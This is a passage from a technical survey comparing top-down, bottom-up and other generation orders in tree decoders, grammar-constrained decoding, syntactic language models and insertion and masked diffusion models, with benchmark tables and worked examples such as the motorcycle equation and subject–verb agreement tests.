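The system rules out combinations of the wrong type, such as two numbers joined by "and". It handles all subtrees of the same height in parallel, which saves time because most query trees have at most 10 levels but 30 to 50 nodes. Decoding was on average 2.2 times as fast as with a top-down decoder.

Accuracy was almost the same in both directions. On Spider, a set of questions about databases that the systems had not seen in training, SmBoP's queries matched the reference 69.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a top-down decoder with the same encoder. SmBoP's queries returned the right answer 71.1% of the time, a record at the time. However, several leading systems left the values out of their queries, so they could not be scored on this measure.

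SmBoP works bottom-up, so it has to choose leaves before determining how they fit together. On the development set, its first 30 leaves included everything the query needed 98.3% of the time, but the unnecessary leaves still led to wrong combinations. When Rubin and Berant supplied exactly the right table and column names, the share of matching queries rose from 74.7% to 79.1%.

### One equation built both ways

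Jie, Li and Lu (2022), in *Learning to Reason Deductively*, applied the bottom-up approach to word problems. Their solver starts with the numbers in the problem and a few constants. At each step it scores every pair of numbers with every operation, picks the best combination, adds the result to its list of numbers, and decides whether to stop. Leaving constants aside, the four numbers in the motorcycle problem give up to 60 combinations at the first step.

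The next table shows how a goal-driven solver and a deductive solver could each reach the correct motorcycle equation.

| Step | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? ÷ ? | 48 × 4 = 192 |
| 2 | (? − ?) ÷ ? | 192 − 172 = 20 |
| 3 | (? × ? − ?) ÷ ? | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 4 | (48 × ? − ?) ÷ ? | 20 ÷ 1 = 20 |
| 5 | (48 × 4 − ?) ÷ ? | |
| 6 | (48 × 4 − 172) ÷ ? | |
| 7 | (48 × 4 − 172) ÷ (? − ?) | |
| 8 | (48 × 4 − 172) ÷ (4 − ?) | |
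| 9 | (48 × 4 − 172) ÷ (4 − 3) | |

The top-down solver has to choose division as the final operation before it has either operand. The bottom-up solver needs fewer steps because it chooses an operator and both operands at once, but it has to select 48 × 4 as a useful intermediate step even though the parking lot does not contain 48 cars.

The bottom-up solver can also reuse a result. In another of Jie and colleagues' examples, a division has remainder 8, the divisor is three more than three times the remainder, and it is also six times the quotient. The dividend is

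((8 × 3 + 3) × (8 × 3 + 3) ÷ 6) + 8 = 129.5.

A top-down decoder starts with the final +, which Jie and colleagues consider an unnatural first step, and then builds 8 × 3 + 3 twice. It writes 15 nodes in total. The deductive solver computes 8 × 3 + 3 = 27 once and uses the result twice, so it needs five steps.

Many comparisons between these systems change the encoder as well as the decoder. The table below mostly avoids this problem because all three models use RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. SVAMP contains problems that its makers altered to catch superficial solvers, for example by adding irrelevant numbers.

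| Decoder | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| String | 88.4% | 30.3% |
| Goal-driven, top-down | 88.5% | 41.0% |
| Deductive, bottom-up | 92.0% | 45.0% |

On Math23K, the deductive solver scored 85.1%, compared with 82.4% for the best earlier tree decoder. If the bottom-up order caused this gain, the gain should probably grow with the length of the equation. It did on Math23K, where the deductive solver led by 12.7 points on equations with at least five operations. But on MathQA, which has harder problems, the two systems compared were level on equations of that length.

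After each step, the solver also updates the vectors of all existing numbers, so that later choices take account of what it has built. Without these updates, its accuracy on Math23K fell from 85.1% to 77.8%. Both designs therefore need information that their order of construction does not provide. Xie and Sun's top-down solver depends on summaries of finished parts, and the bottom-up solver has to update the vectors of unused numbers to reflect what it has built elsewhere.

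### The trade-off

When a top-down decoder chooses an operand, it already has the parent operator and the goal that the operand has to serve, so it can ignore most of the numbers in the problem. The disadvantage is that the decoder has to choose the root before anything below it exists. A half-written tree such as (48 × ? − ?) ÷ ? also has no value, so a program can check its grammar but cannot run it.

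In bottom-up generation, every intermediate result is a complete expression, so a program can compute its value, check its type, or run it as a small query. Jie and colleagues made some use of this on SVAMP by excluding negative intermediate results and operations on a number with itself, which raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.3%. Rubin and Berant point out that running partial queries could guide the search, but they did not try it because it would have slowed training.

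As with forward proofs, the difficulty is choosing among many valid pieces before their use is clear. In one problem, an orchard has 255 apple trees, and planting another 35 pear trees would make the two kinds equal in number. If each row has 20 pear trees, how many rows of pear trees are there? The deductive solver began with 255 + 35 instead of 255 − 35 and arrived at 14.5 rows instead of 11. Both expressions are valid, and the solver gave the addition a probability of 0.068 and the subtraction 0.062. When Jie and colleagues reworded the sentence to state that there are 35 fewer pear trees, the subtraction became more probable than the addition, so the mistake came at least partly from misreading the original sentence.

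In all these systems, the encoder reads the whole question before the decoder starts, so it can work out part of the plan in advance whether the decoder builds the tree from the top or the bottom. This may be why the direction made so little difference on Spider. Rubin and Berant also cite a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which top-down and bottom-up parsers that made one decision at a time performed about equally well.

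Lou and Tu (2023), in *AMR Parsing with Causal Hierarchical Attention and Pointers*, compared top-down and bottom-up generation within a single system. Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents a sentence's meaning as a graph. For the sentence "Employees liked their city tour", the graph connects "like" to the people and to the tour, and "tour" to "city". In the top-down versions, the model writes an opening bracket before each subtree. In the bottom-up version, it writes no brackets, but after completing a subtree it writes an end marker with a pointer to where the subtree began.

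The score, called Smatch, measures the overlap between the model's graph and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaged over three runs, the two top-down versions scored 82.63 and 82.60, and the bottom-up version scored 82.57. A model with no special treatment of trees scored 82.38, with a standard deviation of 0.12 between runs. Given that variation, the differences between top-down and bottom-up are far too small to matter.

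The comparison is narrow, however. Both forms put "like" first and "tour" before "city", and only the decision about where a subtree begins moves from the start to the end. The pointer elegantly solves the missing-bracket problem from (3 + 4) × 2 by letting the model in effect add the opening bracket afterwards. The pointer brought no gain, which suggests that the model could already infer from the sentence where the brackets belonged.

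### Why general models took over

Text decoders displaced tree decoders mainly because of pretraining, not because strings turned out to be a better format. According to Lou and Tu, developers found that a pretrained model, after some further training, could match or beat specialized AMR systems even while writing the graph as ordinary text. Research then turned to training methods, and fewer people worked on special decoders. A decoder with its own operations, such as splitting goals or joining subtrees, usually has to learn them from a small set of annotated examples, whereas a pretrained text decoder has already learned from a vast amount of text.

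In Jie and colleagues' experiments, changing the encoder raised accuracy on SVAMP more than changing the decoder did. With the same encoder, replacing the goal-driven decoder with the deductive one raised accuracy by 4 points. Keeping the deductive decoder and replacing RoBERTa with the largest encoder they tried raised it by almost 15 points, from 48.9% to 63.6%.

Specialized decoders are also restricted to one kind of output, and some can use only certain values. SmBoP cannot use a value that does not appear in the question, and the deductive solver can only combine numbers from the text and a fixed list of constants. A general model can write an equation, a query or a program, and it can first work out the parts in a chain of thought.

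For a while, the older designs still did better on new combinations of familiar parts. In *Laziness Is a Virtue When It Comes to Compositionality*, Crouse, Kapanipathi and colleagues (2023) built a bottom-up parser that expands only the most promising subtrees. It outperformed general-purpose parsers on CFQ, which tests such combinations, and on three sets of database questions.

### A mask over the next token

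The tree decoders' idea of allowing only grammatical choices is still widely used. Yin and Neubig's decoder applied this limit to its choice of grammar rules, and software can now impose a similar limit on the tokens of any language model. In grammar-constrained decoding, the model still writes ordinary tokens from left to right, while a parser follows the text and finds the tokens that could lead to a valid output. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities.

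Suppose the grammar allows sums and products with brackets, and the model has written `( 3 + 4`. It gives × a probability of 0.5, the closing bracket 0.3, and the end of the text 0.2. The text can't end while a bracket is open, so the mask removes that option. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.625 for × and 0.375 for the bracket. In practice, a single token can contain several symbols, such as a bracket and an operator, so the software has to work out which tokens are allowed in each state of the parser. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) introduces a faster way to prepare this information.

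The output is guaranteed to be valid if the mask never lets the model reach a dead end and the model finishes before its token limit. But the model still writes from left to right. After 3 + 4, the mask still allows × 2, and it can't go back to add the opening bracket needed for (3 + 4) × 2.

A program can follow the grammar and still use a variable that it never created, and a query can name a column that the database does not have. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) prevents such errors by updating the grammar during generation. When the model declares a variable, the grammar adds the variable's name to the list of names allowed later. In tests with models of up to 236 billion parameters, this eliminated references to things that do not exist, but the model could still choose the wrong variable from the list.

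Masked diffusion models need a different check because they can leave gaps in the middle of a program. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) develops one for several languages, including C++ and Java. One baseline in the paper makes the diffusion model write from left to right so that the usual mask works.

### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid text, but not how likely it is to do so. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes strings of five binary digits, all 32 equally likely. The grammar allows the 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. To preserve the model's preferences, each of these 17 valid strings should have probability 1/17.

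Under the mask, the model starts with 0 half the time, because both first digits are allowed and the choice doesn't depend on how few valid strings start with 0. After a 0, only zeros are allowed, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 and each of the other strings gets only 1/32.

In 2024, Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed grammar-aligned decoding to correct this. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains the method. Let c(w_1 … w_i) be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from these tokens, ends up with a valid text. The correct probability of the next token is

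p(w_i | w_1 … w_{i−1}) · c(w_1 … w_i) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same product over all possible next tokens. In the example, c is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore

(1/2 · 1/16) / (1/2 · 1/16 + 1/2 · 1) = 1/17.

The ordinary mask replaces c with 1 whenever c is above zero. Computing c exactly is usually impractical because it depends on all possible continuations. Park and colleagues' algorithm starts by assuming that every continuation is valid, then lowers its estimates of c as it samples texts and finds invalid ones. Letting the model write freely and discarding invalid texts gives exactly the right probabilities but can take very many attempts. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) shows that c can be computed exactly for some simple kinds of grammar.

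How much the distortion matters depends on how often the model would break the grammar without a mask. Let v be the probability that it writes a valid text unaided. The mask never lowers the probability of a valid text, because it only divides token probabilities by numbers no greater than 1. The correct distribution doesn't either, because it divides the text's original probability by v. Both distributions therefore give each valid text at least its original probability. Those original probabilities add up to v, so the two distributions can disagree about at most the remaining 1 − v of the probability. In the example, 1 − v is 15/32, and the distortion is nearly as large. For a model that follows the grammar 98% of the time, the distortion is at most 2%.

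### Constraints that reject good programs

By the same reasoning, a mask cannot make any correct answer less likely if every correct answer is valid. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that masking does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. The losses that Fan and others measured with JSON are consistent with this result, because asking for JSON changes both.

The software that applies the constraint may also reject correct answers. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that checks both grammar and types while a model writes TypeScript, a common language for web programs. Types record what kind of value each variable holds, and type errors cause about 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript written by models. The table shows results for three of the six models on HumanEval, a set of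 159 short programming problems, with little randomness in token choice.

| Model | Compiles, free | Compiles, constrained | Passes all tests, free | Passes all tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.8% | 90.7% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 98.3% | 94.6% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

The constrained models' programs compiled less often mainly because many were cut off at the limit Biagiola and colleagues set for each attempt, 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Apart from these unfinished programs, only 0.69% of the constrained outputs were invalid. With more randomness, the constraint helped some weaker models produce programs that compiled. It raised CodeLlama-34B's compilation rate from 85.5% to 92.0%, but the model did not pass more tests.

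One cause of the trouble is that the tool checks the text from left to right and does not support forward references. A TypeScript function can call a helper function defined further down, and models often write programs this way, but the tool rejects the call. The model then has to continue with text to which it assigns low probability, and it may never recover. The constraint therefore imposes a stricter order than the model needed to write the program from left to right.

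Biagiola and colleagues also tested grammar constraints while controlling how complete they were. A complete constraint, which accepts every valid program, raised the share of correct programs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete constraints lowered that share by as much as 97%. Larger models gain less from a complete constraint because they already make few grammatical mistakes.

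Developers can also train the model to suit the constraint. In Biagiola and colleagues' tests, this cut timeouts by 53% to 73%. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points on three tasks from a similar method that uses reinforcement learning and needs no correct outputs to learn from.

For a strong model, checking the finished program may be simpler. The compiler then processes the whole text, including helpers defined at the end, so the order in which the model wrote them no longer matters. Since Qwen's unconstrained programs compiled 98% of the time, few would need a second attempt because they failed to compile.

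## Sentences generated together with their parse trees

The decoders in the previous section read a complete question before they started on a tree, and they often did about equally well top-down and bottom-up. A language model that writes a sentence from scratch has no question to work from. To test whether order matters more in that case, researchers use syntactic language models, which write a sentence and its parse tree in one sequence. Researchers can change when the model writes each part of the tree while keeping the sentences and trees the same.

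A parse tree has words at its leaves and phrases at its inner nodes. In "The hungry cat meows", the root is the whole sentence, S. Its children are the noun phrase (NP) "The hungry cat" and the verb phrase (VP) "meows".

### Open, write and close

*Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that builds such trees with three kinds of action. It can open a labeled phrase, write a word, or close the phrase it opened most recently. It keeps its unfinished work on a stack. In the table, square brackets mark a finished phrase.

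| Step | Action | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open S | (S |
| 2 | open NP | (S, (NP |
| 3 | write "The" | (S, (NP, The |
| 4 | write "hungry" | (S, (NP, The, hungry |
| 5 | write "cat" | (S, (NP, The, hungry, cat |
| 6 | close | (S, [The hungry cat] |
| 7 | open VP | (S, [The hungry cat], (VP |
| 8 | write "meows" | (S, [The hungry cat], (VP, meows |
| 9 | close | (S, [The hungry cat], [meows] |
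| 10 | close | [The hungry cat meows] |

At step 6, the model replaces the three words on the stack with a single vector for the whole phrase. A small recurrent network computes this vector from the label NP and the three words. Dyer and colleagues call this composition. The model builds the tree from the top down, opening each phrase before writing anything inside it.

A programming error in the original version gives some idea of how much composition matters. The program replaced the last part of every phrase with a second copy of the label, so the vector for "The hungry cat" contained no information about the word "cat". After Dyer and colleagues fixed this, the model's score for finding the right parse tree rose from 92.4 to 93.3 in English and from 82.7 to 86.9 in Chinese. Its perplexity fell from 171.9 to 148.5 in Chinese but rose slightly in English, from 102.4 to 105.2. An ordinary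 recurrent network did worse in both languages, with perplexities of 207.3 in Chinese and 113.4 in English.

### Three orders for one tree

Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, compared three orders of building the parse tree. (An LSTM is a type of recurrent network.) They tested whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject. Jia (2019), in a blog post of the same title, gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to be "are" because its subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A noun like "cabinet" that could mislead the model is called an attractor. The model passes if, after "The keys to the cabinet", it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

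Here are the three orders for the sentence about the cat:

| Order | Actions |
|---|---|
| Top-down | open S, open NP, The, hungry, cat, close, open VP, meows, close, close |
| Left-corner | The, open NP, hungry, cat, close, open S, meows, open VP, close, close |
| Bottom-up | The, hungry, cat, join 3 as NP, meows, join 1 as VP, join 2 as S, stop |

The model generates the words in the same order each time, and only the timing of its decisions about phrases changes. In left-corner order, it opens a phrase just after finishing the phrase's first part. In bottom-up order, it generates all the parts first, then selects how many of them to join and how to label the resulting phrase.

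The next table shows how often each model gave the wrong verb a higher probability than the correct one, averaged over ten training runs. The plain model is an LSTM that generates only words.

| Attractors | Plain | Top-down | Left-corner | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| 4 | 14.1% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

With four attractors, all three grammars had much lower error rates than the plain model, and top-down had a slightly lower rate than the other two. Kuncoro and colleagues report that top-down's lead is statistically significant, but it is only 0.8 or 1.0 points, which is about five of the 561 test sentences with four attractors. The results of individual runs also overlapped, with error rates from 7.9% to 9.8% for top-down and from 9.0% to 11.3% for bottom-up. Sentences with four attractors are also rare, since about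 95% of the test sentences had none.

The proposed explanation is that building the tree top-down makes the model predict upcoming structure. Just before the verb, the top-down model has an open sentence, a finished subject and an open verb phrase on its stack, while the bottom-up model has only the subject. The bottom-up model keeps fewer items on its stack, with an average of 7.4 compared with 12.3 for the top-down model. The three models had nearly the same perplexity on words and trees together, with 94.9 for top-down, 95.9 for left-corner and 96.5 for bottom-up.

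Composition made a larger difference than order. An LSTM that wrote the same brackets without composing phrases was no better than the plain LSTM on sentences with several attractors. A composed vector for "The keys to the cabinet" can represent mainly "keys", which puts the subject next to the verb no matter how many words separate them in the sentence.

A model could do well on this test by remembering the first noun and ignoring the structure. In their slides on the study, Kuncoro and colleagues note that the subject is also the first noun of the sentence in about 80% of the cases with several attractors, and a control test indicated that the plain LSTM relied on this cue. They ran the control only on the plain LSTM and the top-down grammar, so it does not show whether the three orders differ in how much they use the cue.

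Models can also do well on this test without trees. Jia mentions that BERT, a later Transformer trained on plain text, had an error rate of only 3% to 4% with one to four attractors. However, BERT can also use the words after the verb, so the figures are not directly comparable.

### A finished phrase as one vector

Recurrent neural network grammars are slow to train, because each sentence has to go through the network one action at a time. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, get a similar effect from a Transformer by restricting its attention, so that it can process a whole text in parallel during training. The model reads every closing bracket twice:

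```
(S (NP the blue bird NP) NP) (VP sings VP) VP) S) S)
```

At the first `NP)`, the model can use only the opening bracket and the three words of the phrase, which it combines into one vector. At the second `NP)`, it predicts what comes next using everything on the stack, which now includes that vector. From then on, the model has no direct access to "the", "blue" and "bird", so any information about the bird that it uses to predict "sings" has to come from the vector.

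With this restriction, the Transformer Grammar did better on a set of English syntax tests than a plain Transformer and one that wrote the same trees with unrestricted attention. It also did better than Gopher and Chinchilla, which had at least 250 times as many parameters. On whole documents, though, its perplexity was much worse than the plain model's, because each earlier sentence was reduced to one vector. Sartran and colleagues found that the restriction makes it harder to copy earlier words. An article that names a person in its first sentence will probably use the name again, and a vector for the whole sentence may not preserve it exactly.

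### Binary and non-binary trees

Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, trained sixteen models that differed in four choices. The trees were binary or non-binary, and the model wrote them top-down or bottom-up. Either the Transformer itself composed the phrases, or a small separate network did. Finally, the words of a finished phrase were either masked, as in Transformer Grammars, or still available. Here is "Write an essay quickly" in each combination of tree and order:

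| Tree | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | ( ( Write ( an essay ) ) quickly ) | Write an essay ) ) quickly ) |
| Non-binary | ( Write ( an essay ) quickly ) | Write an essay ) quickly ) |

In a binary tree, a closing bracket always joins the last two items, so the bottom-up model never needs an opening bracket. In a non-binary tree, a closing bracket after "essay" could end a phrase that starts at "Write", "an" or "essay", so the model also has to predict where the phrase starts. It does this with a pointer much like the one Lou and Tu used for graphs of meaning.

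Measuring the perplexity of such a model takes an extra step. The model gives a probability p(x, y) to a sentence x together with a tree y, and the probability of the sentence alone is

p(x) = Σ p(x, y), with y running over all possible trees.

A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible binary trees, even without labels. Zhao and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of only 300 trees, sampled from a separate parser. Leaving out the others can only make the sum too small, so the result is an upper limit on the perplexity, whereas the plain model's perplexity is exact.

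The table gives the results for the eight models in which the Transformer composes the phrases. The grammar score comes from tests of six kinds of English construction. The plain model had a perplexity of 17.31 and a grammar score of 64.1.

| Tree | Finished phrases | Perplexity, top-down | Perplexity, bottom-up | Grammar, top-down | Grammar, bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | available | 22.02 | 19.99 | 79.4 | 77.5 |
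| Binary | masked | 26.50 | 21.32 | 80.9 | 79.7 |
| Non-binary | available | 18.11 | 19.36 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| Non-binary | masked | 22.30 | 22.01 | 75.6 | 73.4 |

Zhao and colleagues recommend writing binary trees bottom-up and non-binary trees top-down. Their results clearly support the recommendation for binary trees. Bottom-up generation gave lower perplexity in all four comparisons, including the two with a separate composing network, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. When the researchers trained one of the sixteen models three times, its perplexity had a standard deviation of only 0.09, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

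The bottom-up models' advantage may come partly from their shorter sequences. A binary tree over 20 words takes 39 symbols bottom-up and 58 top-down, because the top-down version has both opening and closing brackets. Zhao and colleagues kept both for technical reasons, although a phrase with exactly two parts does not need its end marked. On the grammar tests, however, the top-down models scored higher in three of the four comparisons with binary trees, by at most 1.9 points.

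For non-binary trees, the evidence is more mixed. Top-down generation had lower perplexity when finished phrases remained available, but bottom-up generation did when they were masked. The recommendation is also based on speed, because models that wrote non-binary trees bottom-up were the slowest in the study. A separate composing network worked well for binary trees but failed on non-binary ones, with grammar scores of 41 to 52 in either order.

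Masking had a clearer effect than order. It raised perplexity in all eight comparisons and lowered summary quality in every pair tested, but it helped with binary trees on the grammar tests.

### Depth-first, breadth-first and production-rule order

Top-down and bottom-up building are both depth-first, meaning that the model finishes one phrase before it starts on the next. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Does Traversal Order Matter?*, add two orders that are not. The difference is visible in a sentence whose subject contains another phrase. Here PP stands for a prepositional phrase:

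```
                 S
             /       \
          NP           VP
        /    \        /  \
      NP      PP    are  missing
     /  \    /  \
   The keys to   NP
                /  \
              the  cabinet
```

Following the published procedures gives these three sequences:

```
Depth-first
(S (NP (NP The keys NP) (PP to (NP the cabinet NP) PP) NP) (VP are missing VP) S)

Breadth-first
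(S (NP (VP S) (NP (PP NP) are missing VP) The keys NP) to (NP PP) the cabinet NP)

Production-rule
(S (NP (VP S) (NP (PP NP) The keys NP) to (NP PP) the cabinet NP) are missing VP)
```

All three sequences contain the same 19 symbols. In the two new orders, a closing symbol such as `S)` means that the list of the phrase's parts is complete, although the model may not have filled in those parts yet. Both sequences therefore begin by listing the sentence's two parts, an NP and a VP, as a grammar rule does. The breadth-first model then works through the tree level by level, while the production-rule model finishes the first part of a phrase before moving to the second.

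The breadth-first model writes "are missing" before "The keys", so it has to choose between "are" and "is" before it has written a subject, and then write a subject that agrees. The chain rule allows this in principle, but it reverses the dependency that the agreement test measures. Production-rule order keeps the words of this sentence in place, but it can move words in other sentences. In the non-binary tree of "Write an essay quickly", both new orders put "quickly" before "an essay", because "quickly" is a direct part of the sentence and the words "an" and "essay" are one level further down. The comparison therefore changes the order of some words as well as the order of the phrase symbols.

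Liu and colleagues trained models with about 109 million parameters on news text, using binary and non-binary trees, with and without labels such as NP. For each kind of tree and each order, they trained one model that masks finished phrases, one that keeps them available and one that does not compose phrases. Binary trees with labels worked badly in every order, with perplexities above 30, so the researchers dropped them from later tests.

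The table shows results for the other three formats. The perplexity and summary scores are for models that keep finished phrases available, while the BLiMP scores are for models that mask them. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. The summaries are each one sentence long and cover BBC articles. They are scored by ROUGE, which measures how much of their wording matches a reference summary.

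| Test | Tree format | Depth-first | Production-rule | Breadth-first | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | non-binary, labelled | 22.06 | 21.83 | 22.82 | 21.90 |
| | non-binary, unlabelled | 21.74 | 21.87 | 22.76 | 21.90 |
| | binary, unlabelled | 20.57 | 20.38 | 22.11 | 21.90 |
| BLiMP | non-binary, labelled | 71.38 | 70.90 | 69.86 | 69.43 |
| | non-binary, unlabelled | 71.25 | 71.12 | 70.84 | 69.43 |
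| | binary, unlabelled | 72.77 | 71.86 | 71.21 | 69.43 |
| Summaries (ROUGE) | non-binary, labelled | 21.78 | 22.16 | 21.94 | 18.26 |
| | non-binary, unlabelled | 21.46 | 22.17 | 21.91 | 18.26 |
| | binary, unlabelled | 21.00 | 21.65 | 21.10 | 18.26 |

Production-rule order had the lowest perplexity in two formats, but only by about 1%, and depth-first beat it in the third. Across all four formats and all three ways of handling phrases, production-rule order beat depth-first in 4 of 12 comparisons, none of them in models without composition. This is too little evidence to show that an early outline helps a model predict text.

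The evidence on summaries is better. Production-rule order scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher than depth-first order in the table. Liu and colleagues do not report how much their scores vary between training runs, but in Zhao and colleagues' repeated runs, the summary scores had a standard deviation of only 0.06. On BLiMP, depth-first order with masking scored highest of all the tree models in each format, beating production-rule order with masking by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that an outline of what is coming helps with generating text, while finishing each phrase before starting the next helps with grammar.

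Breadth-first order had higher perplexity than depth-first in all 12 comparisons. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the first words coming late, which means the model must decide on much of the tree without them. The delay is longest in deep binary trees. For unlabelled binary trees, the gap between the two orders was 1.5 points, about twice the gap for labelled non-binary trees.

### Comparison with plain models

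Liu and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that the tree models were clearly better than a plain model of the same size on every evaluation. Only 7 of the 36 tree models had a measured perplexity below the plain model's 21.90, although the values reported for the others are upper limits and the true ones may be lower. On BLiMP, 8 of 27 tree models did worse than the plain one, and on summaries, 3 of 27 did. The best tree models beat the plain one by 3.3 points on BLiMP and 3.9 on summaries, far more than the differences between orders.

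The comparison on summaries also favours the tree models, because they get the article's parse trees as well as its words, while the plain model gets only the words. Zhao and colleagues found a similar advantage and point out that this extra information could explain it. In their tests, a model that wrote trees without composing phrases produced the best summaries, so composition does not seem to be the reason for the advantage. The tree models were also slower, taking 26 to 84 milliseconds per token, compared with 5.6 for the plain model.

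The studies that compare building orders all take their training trees from an outside parser. The parser reads the whole sentence, so its tree for the words before a verb could reveal something about the verb. Kuncoro and colleagues checked this by letting the top-down grammar find its own tree for the words so far. On a sample of sentences with four attractors, its error rate was 7.1%, compared with 9.4% with the parser's trees, so its success did not depend on information about the verb in those trees. Real syntax does seem to matter, because when Zhao and colleagues replaced the parser's trees with ones that always branched left or always branched right, grammar scores fell to 54.2 and 42.5 respectively, below the plain model's 64.1. But none of these studies measured how the parser's mistakes affect the comparison between orders, and a model free to choose its own trees might do best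 with a different order.

The benefit of trees may also shrink as models grow. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to a billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens of text, not counting the tree symbols. Tree symbols make a sequence longer, which gives the model more computation for each word. To separate this effect from that of syntax, they also trained plain models with one or two meaningless pause tokens after every text token.

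| Model with a billion parameters | Average on 11 tasks | BLiMP | Syntax tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Plain, two pauses per token | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |
| Tree, one closing symbol per phrase | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Tree, two closing symbols per phrase | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |

On the 11 tasks, which include science questions and common-sense reasoning, two pauses did as well as the better of the two tree formats. The tree models kept a small lead on grammar, at most 2.1 points over the plain model on BLiMP, compared with more than 10 points at 100 million parameters. But the smaller models had learned from a much smaller collection of BBC articles, so the difference in lead could come from the data as well as model size.

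Wang and colleagues deliberately left other traversal orders out of their study, but one of their smaller experiments comes close to a bottom-up order. They removed the opening symbols, so that "Cats chase mice" became `Cats chase mice VP) S)`. In models with 100 and 500 million parameters, this slightly raised perplexity, lowered the quality of summaries and improved the syntax score. They did not repeat the experiment with a billion parameters. Both tree models of that size opened every phrase before writing its words.

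## Language models that choose their own generation order

The syntactic language models wrote their trees in an order fixed by researchers. A model could instead choose at each step which part of the text to write next. But the model isn't given the dependencies between tokens, so it needs a rule for choosing. A rule that works well for one task may pick a bad order for another.

### Templates and insertions

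In *The Importance of Generation Order in Language Modeling*, Ford, Duckworth and colleagues (2018) trained models to write each sentence in two passes. The first pass writes some words and leaves placeholders for the others, which the second pass fills in. For a sentence about a football match, one model first writes words such as "is", "against" and "at", then adds "scotland", "friendly" and "hampden".

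Writing the function words first gave a perplexity of 40.1, compared with 42.4 for the content words first and 41.7 for an ordinary left-to-right model. An arbitrary split of the vocabulary gave 45.2. Ford and colleagues suggest that it may help to settle the syntax first, or to put off rare words, because a rare word written early gives every later prediction an unusual context. The two-pass models had more parameters than the ordinary model, and a left-to-right model of the same size as the two-pass models did slightly better than the best of them, at 39.7.

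In 2019, several groups built models that can insert a word anywhere in an unfinished sentence. *Insertion Transformer* (Stern, Chan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "three friends ate lunch together". The model can start with "ate", add "friends" and "together" on either side, then insert "three" and "lunch". This takes three rounds for five words, and the number of rounds can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the sentence's length. In English-to-German translation, the model matched an ordinary Transformer.

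In *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*, Welleck, Brantley and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write one word, then generate the text to its left and right in the same way. For example, it wrote "how are you?" starting with "are". This order of writing forms a binary tree, which need not match the sentence's grammar because the model learns which word to write first without seeing parse trees. In *Insertion-based Decoding with automatically Inferred Generation Order*, Gu, Liu and Cho (2019) also let their model find its own order and tested it on tasks including translation and writing code. Both groups report results competitive with left-to-right generation.

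Insertion solves the missing-bracket problem. After writing 3 + 4, the model can put an opening bracket at the front and the rest of the expression at the end. But insertion makes training and generation slower. In the Insertion Transformer, every insertion changes the context of all the other tokens, so the model has to recompute its internal states each time, while a left-to-right model can reuse them.

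### How masked diffusion models learn

Masked diffusion models get their flexibility from learning to fill in tokens hidden at random. For each training text, the software draws a masking rate λ between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability λ, and trains the model to minimize

loss = −E[(1/λ) · Σ ln p(x_i | visible tokens)], with i running over the hidden positions.

E is the average over texts, masking rates and choices of hidden tokens. The factor 1/λ makes up for the smaller number of predictions when few tokens are hidden.

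With λ at 0.5, the expression ( 3 + 4 ) × 2 might become □ 3 + □ ) × □. The closing bracket makes the first blank easy to predict. The visible symbols don't determine the two missing numbers, so the model can only learn how likely each possible number is.

A left-to-right model learns seven prediction problems from this expression, one for each position. A masked diffusion model may have to predict any of the seven tokens from any subset of the other six, which makes 7 × 2⁶ = 448 problems. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah et al., 2025) shows that a masked diffusion model's loss is the average of the losses for all possible orders. By the chain rule, order would not matter if the model solved every problem perfectly.

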